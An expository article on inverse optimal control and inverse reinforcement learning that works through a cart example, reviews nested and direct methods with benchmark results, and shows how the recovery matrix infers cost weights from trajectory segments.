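# Inverse optimal control and inverse reinforcement learning from trajectory segments

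## The problem of inferring an objective from behaviour

Inverse optimal control and inverse reinforcement learning are methods for working out what an agent is trying to achieve by watching what it does. The agent can be a driver, a physician, a factory worker or a robot. Both methods output the agent's objective as a function that scores behaviour. Control engineers usually write this function as a cost, which the agent minimises, and machine-learning researchers as a reward, which the agent maximises. The observed agent is conventionally called the expert, and the system that infers the objective is called the learner.

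Most of the theory assumes that the learner observes a task from beginning to end. In practice, a camera may lose sight of the worker, a sensor may drop out, or the learner may need an answer while the task is still under way. The learner must then estimate the objective from segments of the behaviour and improve the estimate as more segments arrive.

### The forward problem

Ordinary planning runs the other way: someone supplies the objective, and the agent has to find good behaviour. In the control-theory version there is a system whose state $x_k$ describes the situation at step $k$. For a robot arm the state holds the angles and speeds of the joints. The input $u_k$ is what the agent does, such as the torque on each joint. The dynamics are the rule that produces the next state:

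$$x_k = f(x_{k-1}, u_k).$$

The input carries the index of the state it leads to, a convention that Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, and Liang, Jin and Mou (2020), in *Learning Objective Functions Incrementally by Inverse Optimal Control*, both use. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and inputs from the start of the task to its end. The objective adds up a cost over the steps,

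$$J = \sum_k c(x_k, u_k),$$

and the forward problem is to find the inputs that make $J$ as small as possible. The solution can be a single optimal trajectory from one starting point, or a policy (engineers say control law), which is a rule giving the right input for every state.

A very small system shows how this goes. Let the state be one number, say the distance of a cart from its target, and let each input simply move the cart:

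$$x_k = x_{k-1} + u_k, \qquad J = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \left( q\,x_k^2 + r\,u_k^2 \right).$$

The number $q$ is the price of being away from the target and $r$ is the price of effort. Take $q = r = 1$ and start at $x_0 = 1$. Because the costs are quadratic and the future looks the same from every step, the smallest cost still to come from a state $x$ has the form $p x^2$ for some number $p$. (This "cost still to come", as a function of the state, is the value function or cost-to-go.) The agent at $x$ therefore picks $u$ to minimise $(x+u)^2 + u^2 + p(x+u)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $u = -\frac{1+p}{2+p}\,x$, and substituting this back gives a minimum of $\frac{1+p}{2+p}\,x^2$. That minimum has to equal $p x^2$, so $p^2 + p - 1 = 0$ and $p = 0.618$. The optimal policy is to remove 61.8% of the remaining distance at each step, and the run begins

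$$u_1 = -0.618,\quad x_1 = 0.382,\quad u_2 = -0.236,\quad x_2 = 0.146.$$

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process instead. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a finite set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. A policy $\pi$ then has the value

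$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, \pi(s_t))\right],$$

the average total reward when each step into the future counts for a little less, and an optimal policy has the highest value from every state. The two vocabularies line up closely.

| | Control theory | Markov decision process |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | state $x$, usually continuous | state $s$, often from a finite set |
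| Choice | input $u$ | action $a$ |
| What happens next | one definite state, $f(x, u)$ | a random state, with probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ |
| Objective | cost, minimised | reward, maximised |
| Later steps | usually full weight | discounted by $\gamma$ per step |
| Rule for acting | control law | policy |

Minimising a cost and maximising a reward differ only in sign, and deterministic dynamics are the special case in which one next state has probability 1. Smoothness is the important difference. When $f$ and the cost are differentiable, the optimality conditions are equations in their derivatives. When the expert chooses from a short list of actions, the conditions are inequalities, one for each action the expert did not choose.

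### Turning it around

In the inverse problem the learner has the dynamics and the behaviour, and the objective is the unknown. A search over all possible cost functions would be hopeless, so most methods assume a form. They take a list of features, known functions of state and input that each measure one aspect of performance (energy, time, risk), and suppose that the cost is a weighted sum of them:

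$$c(x, u) = \omega_1 \phi_1(x, u) + \dots + \omega_r \phi_r(x, u).$$

The learner chooses the features $\phi_i$ and has to infer the weights $\omega_i$. In one test, Liang and colleagues simulate a two-link robot arm with five features: the squared distance of each joint angle and each joint speed from its goal, and the squared torque. The true weights are 1, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the learner has to recover them from the arm's motion.

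Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the optimal trajectory, so a learner can recover the weights only up to scale. Jin and colleagues therefore count any positively rescaled copy of the true weights as a successful recovery. For the cart, the features are $x^2$ and $u^2$, the weights are $q$ and $r$, and only the ratio $q/r$ matters. A learner that knows how the cart moves and what form the cost takes can infer this ratio from the four numbers above without being told that $q = r = 1$, because different ratios produce different behaviour. With $q/r = 0.1$ the optimal cart would cover 27% of the remaining distance at each step, and with $q/r = 4$ it would cover 83%.

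Researchers differ slightly in how they use the names "inverse optimal control" and "inverse reinforcement learning". Jin and colleagues treat them as synonyms, as does the Stanford textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026). Arora and Doshi reserve "inverse optimal control" for methods that output a rule for acting.

### Where the question came from

Control theorists were the first to study this problem. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) started from an optimal policy, asked which criteria lead to it, and solved some simple cases. In the better-known *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) sought every quadratic cost for which a given control law is optimal. He assumed a linear system with a single input and measurable states, and a linear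 control law with constant coefficients. His main theorem is a test on the return difference, which is the difference between a signal sent into the feedback loop and the signal that returns. A stable control law is optimal for some quadratic cost exactly when this difference is at least as large as the signal sent in, at every frequency.

So some workable controllers are not optimal for any cost, at least once the form of the cost is fixed. For the cart, the fraction of the distance that the optimal controller covers in a step grows from 0 towards 1 as $q/r$ grows from zero without limit. A controller with $u_k = -1.5\,x_{k-1}$ would still bring the cart to $x = 0$, overshooting by half the remaining distance at each step, but it is not optimal for any positive $q$ and $r$.

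Fixing the form of the loss function matters because any control system, even an unstable one, is optimal for some loss function. Obermayer and Muckler (1965) pointed this out in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA. They kept Kalman's restrictions and used published mathematical models of human operators to ask what a person doing a tracking task might be optimising. Some of the models fitted the theory badly. A few trends agreed with the idea that operators optimise, but Obermayer and Muckler judged the data inconclusive.

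Russell (1998) brought the question to machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. As Arora and Doshi recount, one motive was to model human and animal behaviour, whose rewards are hard for a scientist to write down. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Two of the three need the expert's entire policy, while the third works from a finite set of observed trajectories, which is closer to the data available in practice. Since many rewards fit the same policy, Ng and Russell choose the reward that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives, and they find it efficiently with linear programming.

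Economists had been working separately on much the same problem, under the name of dynamic discrete choice. A labour economist, for example, watches workers choose between job offers and tries to infer the utility function behind their choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the standard economic model and the entropy-based model common in machine learning are the same model when their scales match. In the economic model, the randomness in people's choices comes from private shocks that the observer cannot see, whereas in the machine-learning model it comes from a built-in preference for varied action. An observer who has only data on states and choices cannot distinguish between these explanations.

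### Why not just copy the behaviour?

Behaviour cloning is a simpler option when the goal is only to imitate the expert. It fits a rule from states to actions by ordinary supervised learning, without inferring an objective or requiring a model of the dynamics. This may well be enough for a machine that will repeat one task in one unchanging setting.

Arora and Doshi, following Russell, argue that a reward transfers better than a policy, because even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable while the reward still applies. Suppose someone fits the cart with a motor four times as strong, so that $x_k = x_{k-1} + 4u_k$. A learner that had copied the rule $u_k = -0.618\,x_{k-1}$ would send the cart from 1 to $-1.47$, then to 2.17, and further out with every step. A learner that had inferred $q/r$ could solve the forward problem again for the new motor, get $u_k = -0.236\,x_{k-1}$,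 and cover 94% of the distance to zero in the first step.

Cloning can also fail when the system stays the same. Gammelli and colleagues describe how small errors in a cloned policy add up until the learner reaches states the expert never visited, where it has nothing to copy. With an objective, the learner can still evaluate those states, though only as reliably as the features extend to them.

Writing an objective by hand is also difficult. In 1965 Obermayer and Muckler complained that designers chose a performance index by "cut-and-try", adjusting it until the resulting controller looked good, so that the real criterion was the designer's judgement. The 2026 textbook still calls reward design very challenging, and adds that an agent may exploit a badly written reward in ways nobody wanted. Demonstrations let people express such judgements without formulas. In an early and much-cited example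 from Arora and Doshi's survey, researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features and used the resulting reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

Sometimes the aim is to learn the expert's objective without imitating the expert. Health economists want to know how physicians trade risk against benefit, and a self-driving car joining a motorway has to predict whether the car beside it will brake.

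### Segments

That merging car also shows why complete trajectories are a luxury: by the time the other driver has finished the manoeuvre, the prediction is worthless. A segment is any run of consecutive steps from a trajectory,

$$(x_t, u_t),\ (x_{t+1}, u_{t+1}),\ \dots,\ (x_{t+l-1}, u_{t+l-1}).$$

Liang and colleagues allow segments to overlap and to range from a single state and its input to the whole trajectory. For the cart, $(x_1, u_1)$ is a segment of length one and $(x_1, u_1), (x_2, u_2)$ is a segment of length two. Learning is incremental when the learner revises its estimate as each new segment arrives. A single segment may contain too little information to determine the weights, but several together may be enough.

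Occlusion is the best-studied reason for having only segments. In *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (Suresh and Doshi, 2021), a robot learns to sort onions by watching a person on a processing line. Other workers get between the camera and the sorter, and the robot cannot always distinguish a blemished onion from a sound one. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (Shahryari and Doshi, 2017), a learner trying to slip past a patrolling robot sees only part of its route but can also hear its movements. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats each state of the expert as either fully visible or fully hidden, which leaves gaps in an otherwise exact record. Failed or short-range sensors leave the same kind of gaps.

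Travel data are messier. Mobility records often omit actions, come at irregular intervals and leave parts of the path ambiguous, according to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on route and activity choice. The review recommends averaging over all the routes that fit the data rather than choosing one best guess before learning begins. Suresh and Doshi do something similar with the hidden parts of the onion sorter's trajectory. The alternative is to use only what the learner observed, which avoids adding invented data but may leave out informative moments.

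Medical records can include a clinician's whole sequence of decisions but omit information the clinician acted on. Cutting the data into segments does not address this gap. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that such experts act nearly optimally and estimates how much information the record might lack.

A learner might prefer segments even when full records are available. Jin and colleagues mention the computation that long trajectories require and the wish to identify a cost function online, during the motion. Their method computes a recovery matrix from the segment, and its rank indicates whether the data so far are enough.

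A segment is harder to use than a full trajectory because the expert plans ahead. The size of the cart's first input, $-0.618$, depends partly on the costs at every later step. A learner given only $(x_1, u_1)$ has to explain that input without data from those steps.

### What the learner takes for granted

Arora and Doshi's definition of the inverse problem assumes that the learner observes every trajectory completely and without error. Segment methods do not require complete trajectories, but their basic form still assumes that the observed parts are free of error. They also make four other assumptions.

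1. The learner knows the dynamics. If its $f$ is wrong, it judges the expert's inputs against the wrong set of alternatives, and the error passes into the weights.

2. The learner knows the features. Jin and colleagues need only a list that includes the right ones, since irrelevant features can take a weight of zero. Nothing in the method supplies a feature that is absent from the list.

3. The expert is optimal. For Jin and colleagues a local optimum will do, meaning a trajectory that no small change would improve. Real travellers, as *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* notes, also make mistakes, explore and follow habits.

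4. The objective stays fixed, so that a segment from Monday and a segment from Friday constrain the same weights. People change their minds and tasks have phases, and Jin and colleagues name the splitting of a long motion into parts with different costs as one use for short observations.

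## Recovering a cost function from a complete trajectory

Two families of methods recover the weights from a complete trajectory. A nested method starts with initial weights, solves the forward problem with them, compares the result with the demonstration and adjusts the weights. A direct method doesn't solve the forward problem. It substitutes the recorded states and inputs into equations that every optimal trajectory must satisfy, then looks for the weights that come closest to satisfying them.

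### Guessing, solving and comparing

The cart is small enough to run a nested method by hand. For a general ratio $\rho = q/r$, the optimal cart covers a fraction $a$ of the remaining distance at each step, where $a$ is the positive root of

$$a^2 + \rho a - \rho = 0.$$

The learner has seen the cart cover 61.8%, so $a = 0.618$. If it guesses $\rho = 0.1$, the forward problem gives only $a = 0.27$, so it has to increase $\rho$, the weight on distance.

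Trial and error will eventually find the weights of the cost function, and bilevel methods, so called because one optimisation sits inside another, began roughly this way. In *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems* (2013), Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl tested a bilevel method that researchers had developed for human walking. It searches, without using derivatives, for the weights that minimise the squared difference between the predicted and observed trajectories. On linear systems with quadratic costs, it solved the forward problem 129 times on average.

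Using derivatives shortens the search. Differentiating the cart's equation gives $da/d\rho = (1-a)/(2a+\rho)$, which is 1.14 at the first guess, $\rho = 0.1$. The fraction $a$ is 0.35 too low at that guess, so the next guess is $0.1 + 0.35/1.14 = 0.41$. Repeating the step gives 0.79, 0.98 and 1.00.

Pontryagin differentiable programming does the same for systems whose trajectories have no formula. The predicted trajectory at the current weights satisfies a set of optimality conditions. Differentiating these conditions with respect to the weights gives linear equations for the derivative of every state and input. The equations have the form of a control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic cost, which takes little computation to solve, and the chain rule then gives the gradient of the mismatch. In *A Differential Dynamic Programming Framework for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cao,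 Xu and colleagues compute the gradient with differential dynamic programming instead and show that the two methods are equivalent. Their version also handles constraints and can estimate unknown parameters in the dynamics along with the cost.

### Matching features

A learner can also compare totals instead of whole trajectories. If two runs of the cart have the same $\sum x_k^2$ and the same $\sum u_k^2$, they cost the same for every choice of $q$ and $r$. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm on this fact for Markov decision processes. They assume a reward $R(s) = \omega \cdot \phi(s)$, with each feature between 0 and 1 and the absolute values of the weights adding up to at most 1. The feature expectations of a policy are its average discounted feature totals,

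$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\right],$$

and the value of the policy is simply $\omega \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Write $\mu_E$ for the expert's feature expectations. If the learner finds a policy $\tilde\pi$ whose feature expectations lie within $\epsilon$ of $\mu_E$, then

$$|\omega \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - \omega \cdot \mu_E| \le \|\omega\|_2 \, \|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \le \epsilon.$$

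The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second holds because the length of $\omega$ is at most 1. The argument holds for any such $\omega$, so the learner can match the expert's performance without knowing the expert's $\omega$.

The algorithm finds such a policy as follows.

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin $t$.
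3. If $t \le \epsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise solve the forward problem for those weights, add the resulting policy to the collection, and return to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, no reward of the permitted size lets the expert outperform every policy in the collection by more than $\epsilon$. But the policy that comes within $\epsilon$ of the expert may differ from one reward to another. To get a single policy that works for all of them, the learner computes the weighted average of the collected feature expectations that is closest to $\mu_E$. It then draws one policy at the start of each run, using the weights as probabilities, and follows that policy throughout.

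With $k$ features, Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends after at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\right)$$

rounds. They also prove that $\frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$ demonstrations are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability $1-\delta$. For ten features, $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 1 on values that can reach 10, and 95% confidence, that comes to about 12,000 demonstrations.

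The experiments needed far fewer demonstrations. In a driving simulator, one of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, one of which was to hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each demonstration, and a policy chosen by eye from the results drove recognisably in the same style. In the car-hitting style, the collision feature averaged 0.117 for the human driver and 0.133 for the learned policy.

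The guarantee covers only performance. Abbeel and Ng point out that the algorithm need not recover the true reward, although the weights it learned for driving mostly made intuitive sense. Imitation doesn't require the true reward, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to know the objective itself or to plan with it after the dynamics change.

Maximum-margin planning, as Johnson and colleagues describe it, looks for a single set of weights under which the expert's trajectory costs less than every alternative, by a margin that grows with how different the alternative is. At each round, the learner solves a forward problem in which trajectories have their costs reduced according to how much they differ from the expert's, so that the solver returns the strongest competitor. The learner then raises the weights on features that the competitor has more of than the expert, and lowers the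 weights on those it has less of. A penalty on large weights makes the solution unique. The outer problem is convex, so a learner that solves each forward problem exactly can't get stuck at a poor set of weights.

### The optimality conditions

Direct methods start from the calculus of constrained minimisation. The expert minimises the total cost, but each state has to follow from the previous one through the dynamics. The Lagrangian attaches a vector of multipliers $\lambda_k$ to each of these constraints:

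$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{T} \omega^\top \phi(x_k, u_k) + \sum_{k=1}^{T} \lambda_k^\top \big( f(x_{k-1}, u_k) - x_k \big).$$

On any trajectory that the system can follow, the second sum is zero. At an optimum, the derivatives of $L$ with respect to every state and every input are zero as well. Setting them to zero gives two conditions at each step:

$$\lambda_k = \left(\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial x_k}\right)^{\!\top}\!\omega + \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}\right)^{\!\top}\!\lambda_{k+1}, \qquad 0 = \left(\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial u_k}\right)^{\!\top}\!\omega + \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial u_k}\right)^{\!\top}\!\lambda_k.$$

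The multiplier $\lambda_k$, called the costate, is the rate at which the total cost from step $k$ to the end changes with the state $x_k$. The first condition splits this rate into the direct effect on the cost at step $k$ and the effect on later costs through the next state. The second condition requires that, at an optimum, the immediate effect of a small change in the input cancels its effect on later costs through the next state. No cost is incurred after the last step, so $\lambda_{T+1} = 0$.

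These equations can be very hard to solve when planning a trajectory, because the unknown states and inputs appear inside $f$ and $\phi$. The learner already has the states and inputs, so it can compute the value of every derivative. The equations are then linear in the remaining unknowns, the weights and costates.

Shorten the cart's task to two steps, with $q = r = 1$ and $x_0 = 1$ as before. The optimal inputs are $-0.6$ and $-0.2$, and they take the cart to 0.4 and then 0.2. A learner with these four numbers writes

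$$\lambda_k = 2q\,x_k + \lambda_{k+1}, \qquad 2r\,u_k + \lambda_k = 0.$$

At the last step $\lambda_3 = 0$, so the first condition gives $\lambda_2 = 0.4q$. The second gives $\lambda_2 = 0.4r$, and therefore $q = r$. The earlier step also gives $q = r$, since $\lambda_1 = 1.2q$ and $\lambda_1 = 1.2r$.

When an input reaches its limit, the second condition becomes an inequality instead of an equation. For example, an expert running a motor at full power might have wanted more. *Online Inverse Optimal Control for Control-Constrained Discrete-Time Systems* (Molloy, Ford and Perez, 2020) therefore uses this condition only at steps where the input is strictly inside its limits.

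### Minimising the violation

Recorded behaviour rarely satisfies the optimality conditions exactly. The amount by which an equation fails to hold is its residual, and a direct method chooses the weights and costates that make the residuals small. In *Imputing a Convex Objective Function* (2011), Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd formulated this approach for convex optimisation problems in general and showed that finding the weights is itself a convex problem. In one test, they inferred a shopper's utility function from 200 simulated responses to the prices of five products and predicted demand at new prices with an error of 6%.

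Their control example solved a slightly different problem, in which the learner knew the cost of each step and inferred an approximate value function from 100 steps of a sophisticated controller. A simpler controller built on that value function had an average cost of 173.4, compared with 173.0 for the original.

Keshavarz and colleagues also warn that setting all weights and multipliers to zero makes every residual vanish, whatever the expert did. The learner has to exclude this solution, for example by fixing one weight at 1, which also sets the scale of the weights.

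Puydupin-Jamin, Johnson and Bretl (2012), in *A Convex Approach to Inverse Optimal Control*, applied the idea to trajectories, where it becomes ordinary least squares. They modelled a walking person as a unicycle whose cost function penalizes forward speed and turning, with one unknown weight between the two. On simulated paths, the calculation took 0.032 seconds. They then used motion-capture records of people crossing a gymnasium to a doorway-like porch, whose position and orientation varied. The fitted model reproduced the paths only roughly, which Puydupin-Jamin and colleagues attributed to the unicycle model. A weight estimated from 15 walks together predicted the paths better than one estimated from a single walk.

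Johnson and colleagues extended the approach to continuous time and compared it with three nested methods. The test systems were random linear systems with quadratic costs, a unicycle, and a flexible rod held at both ends, whose resting shape minimises elastic energy. They gave each method one perfect demonstration and the correct features. The averages over 50 trials were as follows.

| System | Measure | Bilevel | Feature matching | Maximum margin | Direct |
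|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | seconds | 280 | 68 | 117 | 4 |
| | forward problems | 129 | 28 | 48 | 0 |
| | error in weights | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.00000006 |
| Unicycle | seconds | 448 | 63 | 280 | 2 |
| | forward problems | 133 | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| | error in weights | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.00003 |
| Rod | seconds | 95 | 9 | 15 | 1 |
| | forward problems | 71 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| | error in weights | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.00004 |

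The nested methods reproduced the behaviour much better than they recovered the weights. On the rod, feature matching came within 0.006 of the expert's features, but its weights were almost entirely wrong. The test suited the direct method, though, because the features covered the true cost. When Johnson and colleagues added a large unknown term to that cost, the direct method did about as well as the others. Its advantage returned as the term shrank.

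Even a perfect demonstration can leave the weights undetermined. If the cart starts at its target and stays there, all states and inputs are zero, and the conditions hold for any $q$ and $r$. According to Jin and colleagues, *Finite-horizon inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear systems* (Molloy, Ford and Perez, 2018) gave a sufficient condition for a complete trajectory to determine the weights.

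The algebra behind a condition of this sort is short. Start from $\lambda_{T+1} = 0$ and work backwards through the first optimality condition. Every costate becomes a known matrix times $\omega$. Substituting these into the second condition leaves

$$M\omega = 0,$$

where the learner can compute $M$ from the data. If the rank of $M$ is one less than the number of features, all solutions are multiples of a single vector, and the trajectory has fixed the weights up to scale. For the two-step cart,

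$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & -1.2 \\ 0.4 & -0.4 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank 1 for two features. For the cart at rest, $M$ is zero.

### Cost, local minima and prior knowledge

Most of a nested method's running time goes into solving forward problems. A direct method fits the cost function without solving them, but in its usual form it estimates a costate for every time step, so the number of unknowns grows in proportion to the length of the record. With a direct method, Puydupin-Jamin and colleagues needed 0.076 seconds to fit one walk and reconstruct the path, and 16 seconds for fifteen walks.

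Nested methods have two problems with local minima. The mismatch between trajectories is generally not a convex function of the weights, and the forward solver can settle on a different local optimum from the expert's. Direct methods avoid both problems as long as the weights enter the cost linearly. In that case, Englert, Vien and Toussaint, who infer costs for manipulation skills that involve contact, get a quadratic program with guaranteed convergence. However, the conditions that direct methods use are only necessary for optimality. A trajectory that maximises the cost also satisfies them, so the learner should solve the forward problem once at the end to check that the weights reproduce the behaviour.

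The families also differ in where they assume errors come from. Bilevel methods treat the expert as optimal and attribute the mismatch to the observations. Puydupin-Jamin and colleagues assume perfect observations and an expert who is only approximately optimal. This is risky with real sensors because noise can bias the weights.

A direct method needs the features, the states and inputs, and a differentiable model. Feature matching can work from states alone if the learner can solve the forward problem. Jabbari Asl and Uchibe (2025), in *Data-Driven Inverse Optimal Control for Continuous-Time Nonlinear Systems*, compare methods for cases where no model is available. Existing model-free methods let the learner experiment on the system, but most are nested and solve the forward problem again after every update. Direct methods use only the expert's data but require knowledge of how inputs act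 on the system, and for some systems the data cannot determine all the parameters at once. Jabbari Asl and Uchibe estimate the input weights and value function first, then the state cost. Their model-free version solves the forward problem once, at the start.

### Learning from one demonstration

Recent nested methods try to make each forward solution count for more. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, infer a cost from a single demonstration $\tau^*$ by comparing it with a small set of alternatives $\tau_i$. Their model, which comes from the maximum-entropy principle, gives the demonstration the probability

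$$P(\tau^*) = \frac{e^{-C(\tau^*)}}{e^{-C(\tau^*)} + \sum_i e^{-C(\tau_i)}},$$

where $C$ is the total cost under the current weights. Earlier methods of this type draw the alternatives by adding noise to the demonstration. Mehrdad and colleagues generate them by solving the forward problem with the current weights, so a bad guess produces an informative bad trajectory, such as one that goes straight through an obstacle. The learner then looks for a change in the weights that makes the demonstration more probable. It accepts the change only if the new forward solution comes closer to the demonstration in cost or in features, and otherwise tries a smaller step.

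They compared the method, MO-IRL, with two earlier ones that each start from 20 noisy variations of the demonstration. The tasks were steering a point around obstacles and moving a simulated seven-joint Kuka arm past four boxes, with 37 features. The percentage in each cell below is the learned behaviour's extra cost over the optimum, measured with the true weights.

| Task | MO-IRL | IS-IRL | PI²-IRL |
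|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 1 obstacle | 1%, 22 s | 2%, 35 s | 258%, 4 s |
| Point, 4 obstacles | 19%, 10 s | missed target, 86 s | missed target, 10 s |
| Point, 5 obstacles | 13%, 19 s | 16%, 93 s | missed target, 6 s |
| Kuka arm | 14%, 22 s | 18%, 51 s | missed target, 100 s |

For the arm, MO-IRL used 14 sampled trajectories and IS-IRL used 55. When Mehrdad and colleagues moved the boxes and the goal, MO-IRL's trajectory had twice the optimal cost but avoided the boxes. The trajectory from the true weights hit the boxes because the researchers had tuned those weights for the first layout. All the demonstrations came from a solver using known weights, so these results provide little evidence about human experts.

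MO-IRL also cuts trajectories into pieces, which helped in the point tasks. Each piece starts later than the original but runs to the end of the task.

### Why the end matters

The backward calculation of the costates has to start at the end of the task, because that is the only place where the costate is known without the weights. Suppose the recording of the two-step cart stops after the first step, leaving only $x_1 = 0.4$ and $u_1 = -0.6$. If the learner treats this as the whole task, it sets $\lambda_2 = 0$ and gets $0.8q = 1.2r$, or $q/r = 1.5$. The true ratio is 1, and the estimate is too high because the learner attributes all of the effort to the first step, when some of it was for the second. The residual is exactly zero, so it does not reveal the mistake.

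Jin and colleagues measured the effect on a 100-step task with two states, one input and true weights in the ratio 3 : 5 : 1. Standard direct methods recovered the right weights from the first 25 steps, where the motion is most informative. When the record began at step 3, they needed 60 steps. When it began at step 6 or later, they returned weights of roughly 0.02, −0.38 and 0.92, with the negative weight on one of the squared states, until the record reached the end of the task.

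Some tasks don't have a zero costate even at the end. If the expert has to finish at a fixed point, as the walkers at the porch did, the last costate is another unknown. If the task goes on indefinitely, there is no last step, and the optimality conditions in the 2020 paper by Molloy and colleagues leave the final costate undefined. A learner can keep the costate as an unknown in these cases and when a recording is interrupted. For the cart's first step, the conditions then give $1.2r = 0.8q + \lambda_2$. This equation is correct, but any ratio $q/r$ satisfies it with a suitable $\lambda_2$.

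## What a single trajectory segment reveals

A second step of the cart's motion gives the learner another equation. It also adds a costate, but the optimality conditions link the two costates, so the number of unknowns stays the same. Jin and colleagues generalized this into a method in their 2018 preprint, which they revised for a journal as *Inverse Optimal Control from Incomplete Trajectory Observations* (2021).

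### Two steps of the cart

Take the cart whose task never ends. The learner has recorded $x_1 = 0.382$, $u_1 = -0.618$, $x_2 = 0.146$ and $u_2 = -0.236$, and nothing else. The state conditions are $\lambda_1 = 2q\,x_1 + \lambda_2$ and $\lambda_2 = 2q\,x_2 + \lambda_3$. Substituting them into the input conditions leaves

$$2r\,u_1 + 2q\,(x_1 + x_2) + \lambda_3 = 0, \qquad 2r\,u_2 + 2q\,x_2 + \lambda_3 = 0.$$

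The costate $\lambda_3$ stands for the unseen future: it is the rate at which all the costs after the second step change with $x_2$. The learner doesn't know its value, but the same $\lambda_3$ appears in both equations. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$q\,x_1 = r\,(u_2 - u_1),$$

or $0.382\,q = 0.382\,r$, and therefore $q/r = 1$.

The future drops out because the expert's first two pushes can be changed without affecting it. Suppose the expert had pushed slightly harder at the first step and eased off by the same amount at the second. The cart would have been a little closer to its target at $x_1$, but $x_2$ and everything after it would have stayed the same. If the expert is optimal, a small change of this kind can't lower the cost, so the benefit of being closer must exactly balance the change in effort, which gives the equation for $q/r$.

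The equation also holds for the cart whose task ended after two steps, with $x_1 = 0.4$, $u_1 = -0.6$ and $u_2 = -0.2$. It gives $0.4q = 0.4r$, which is again the right ratio. With $q = r = 1$, the learner can then compute $\lambda_3$ without being told in advance which task produced the data. The value is 0 for the task that ended and 0.18 for the endless one.

### The recovery matrix

The same elimination works for any segment. Take the steps from $t$ to $t+l-1$ and write $\boldsymbol\lambda$ for the costates $\lambda_t, \dots, \lambda_{t+l-1}$ stacked in one column. The state and input conditions for these steps are

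$$F_x \boldsymbol\lambda = \Phi_x\,\omega + V \lambda_{t+l}, \qquad F_u \boldsymbol\lambda + \Phi_u\,\omega = 0.$$

The matrices $\Phi_x$ and $\Phi_u$ stack the derivatives of the features with respect to the states and the inputs. $F_u$ has the matrices $(\partial f/\partial u_k)^\top$ along its diagonal. $V$ is zero except for its last block, $(\partial f/\partial x_{t+l-1})^\top$, which connects the segment to the costate just after it. The remaining matrix links each costate to the next:

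$$F_x = \begin{pmatrix} I & -\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top} & & \\ & I & \ddots & \\ & & \ddots & -\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{t+l-2}}\right)^{\!\top} \\ & & & I \end{pmatrix}.$$

With identity blocks on the diagonal and zeros below, $F_x$ always has an inverse. The learner can therefore solve the first equation for $\boldsymbol\lambda$ and substitute the result into the second:

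$$H_1\,\omega + H_2\,\lambda_{t+l} = 0, \qquad H_1 = F_u F_x^{-1}\Phi_x + \Phi_u, \qquad H_2 = F_u F_x^{-1} V.$$

Jin and colleagues call $H = [\,H_1 \;\; H_2\,]$ the recovery matrix. For $r$ features, $n$ state variables and $m$ inputs, it has $ml$ rows and $r+n$ columns. (In these general formulas $r$ is the number of features. In the cart's equations it is still the price of effort.) For the two steps of the endless cart,

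$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.056 & -1.236 & 1 \\ 0.292 & -0.472 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} q \\ r \\ \lambda_3 \end{pmatrix} = 0.$$

The first two columns are $H_1$, and the column of ones is $H_2$. For a complete trajectory with a free end, $\lambda_{T+1}$ is zero, which leaves only $H_1$, the matrix $M$ of the older methods.

In a nonlinear system, the derivatives at the edges of the segment can also depend on the state just before it and the input just after it. The journal version therefore uses $l+1$ recorded points to write the equations for $l$ steps.

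Jin and colleagues derive the equation for three kinds of task: a fixed number of steps with a free final state, a fixed number of steps with a required final state, and a task without end. For the endless task, they differentiate the equation that defines the cost-to-go, whose gradient is the costate. The conditions inside the segment are the same in all three cases. Only the value of the last costate differs, and the learner leaves that value free, so it needs no information about when the task began, how long it will last or how it will end.

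### What the rank shows

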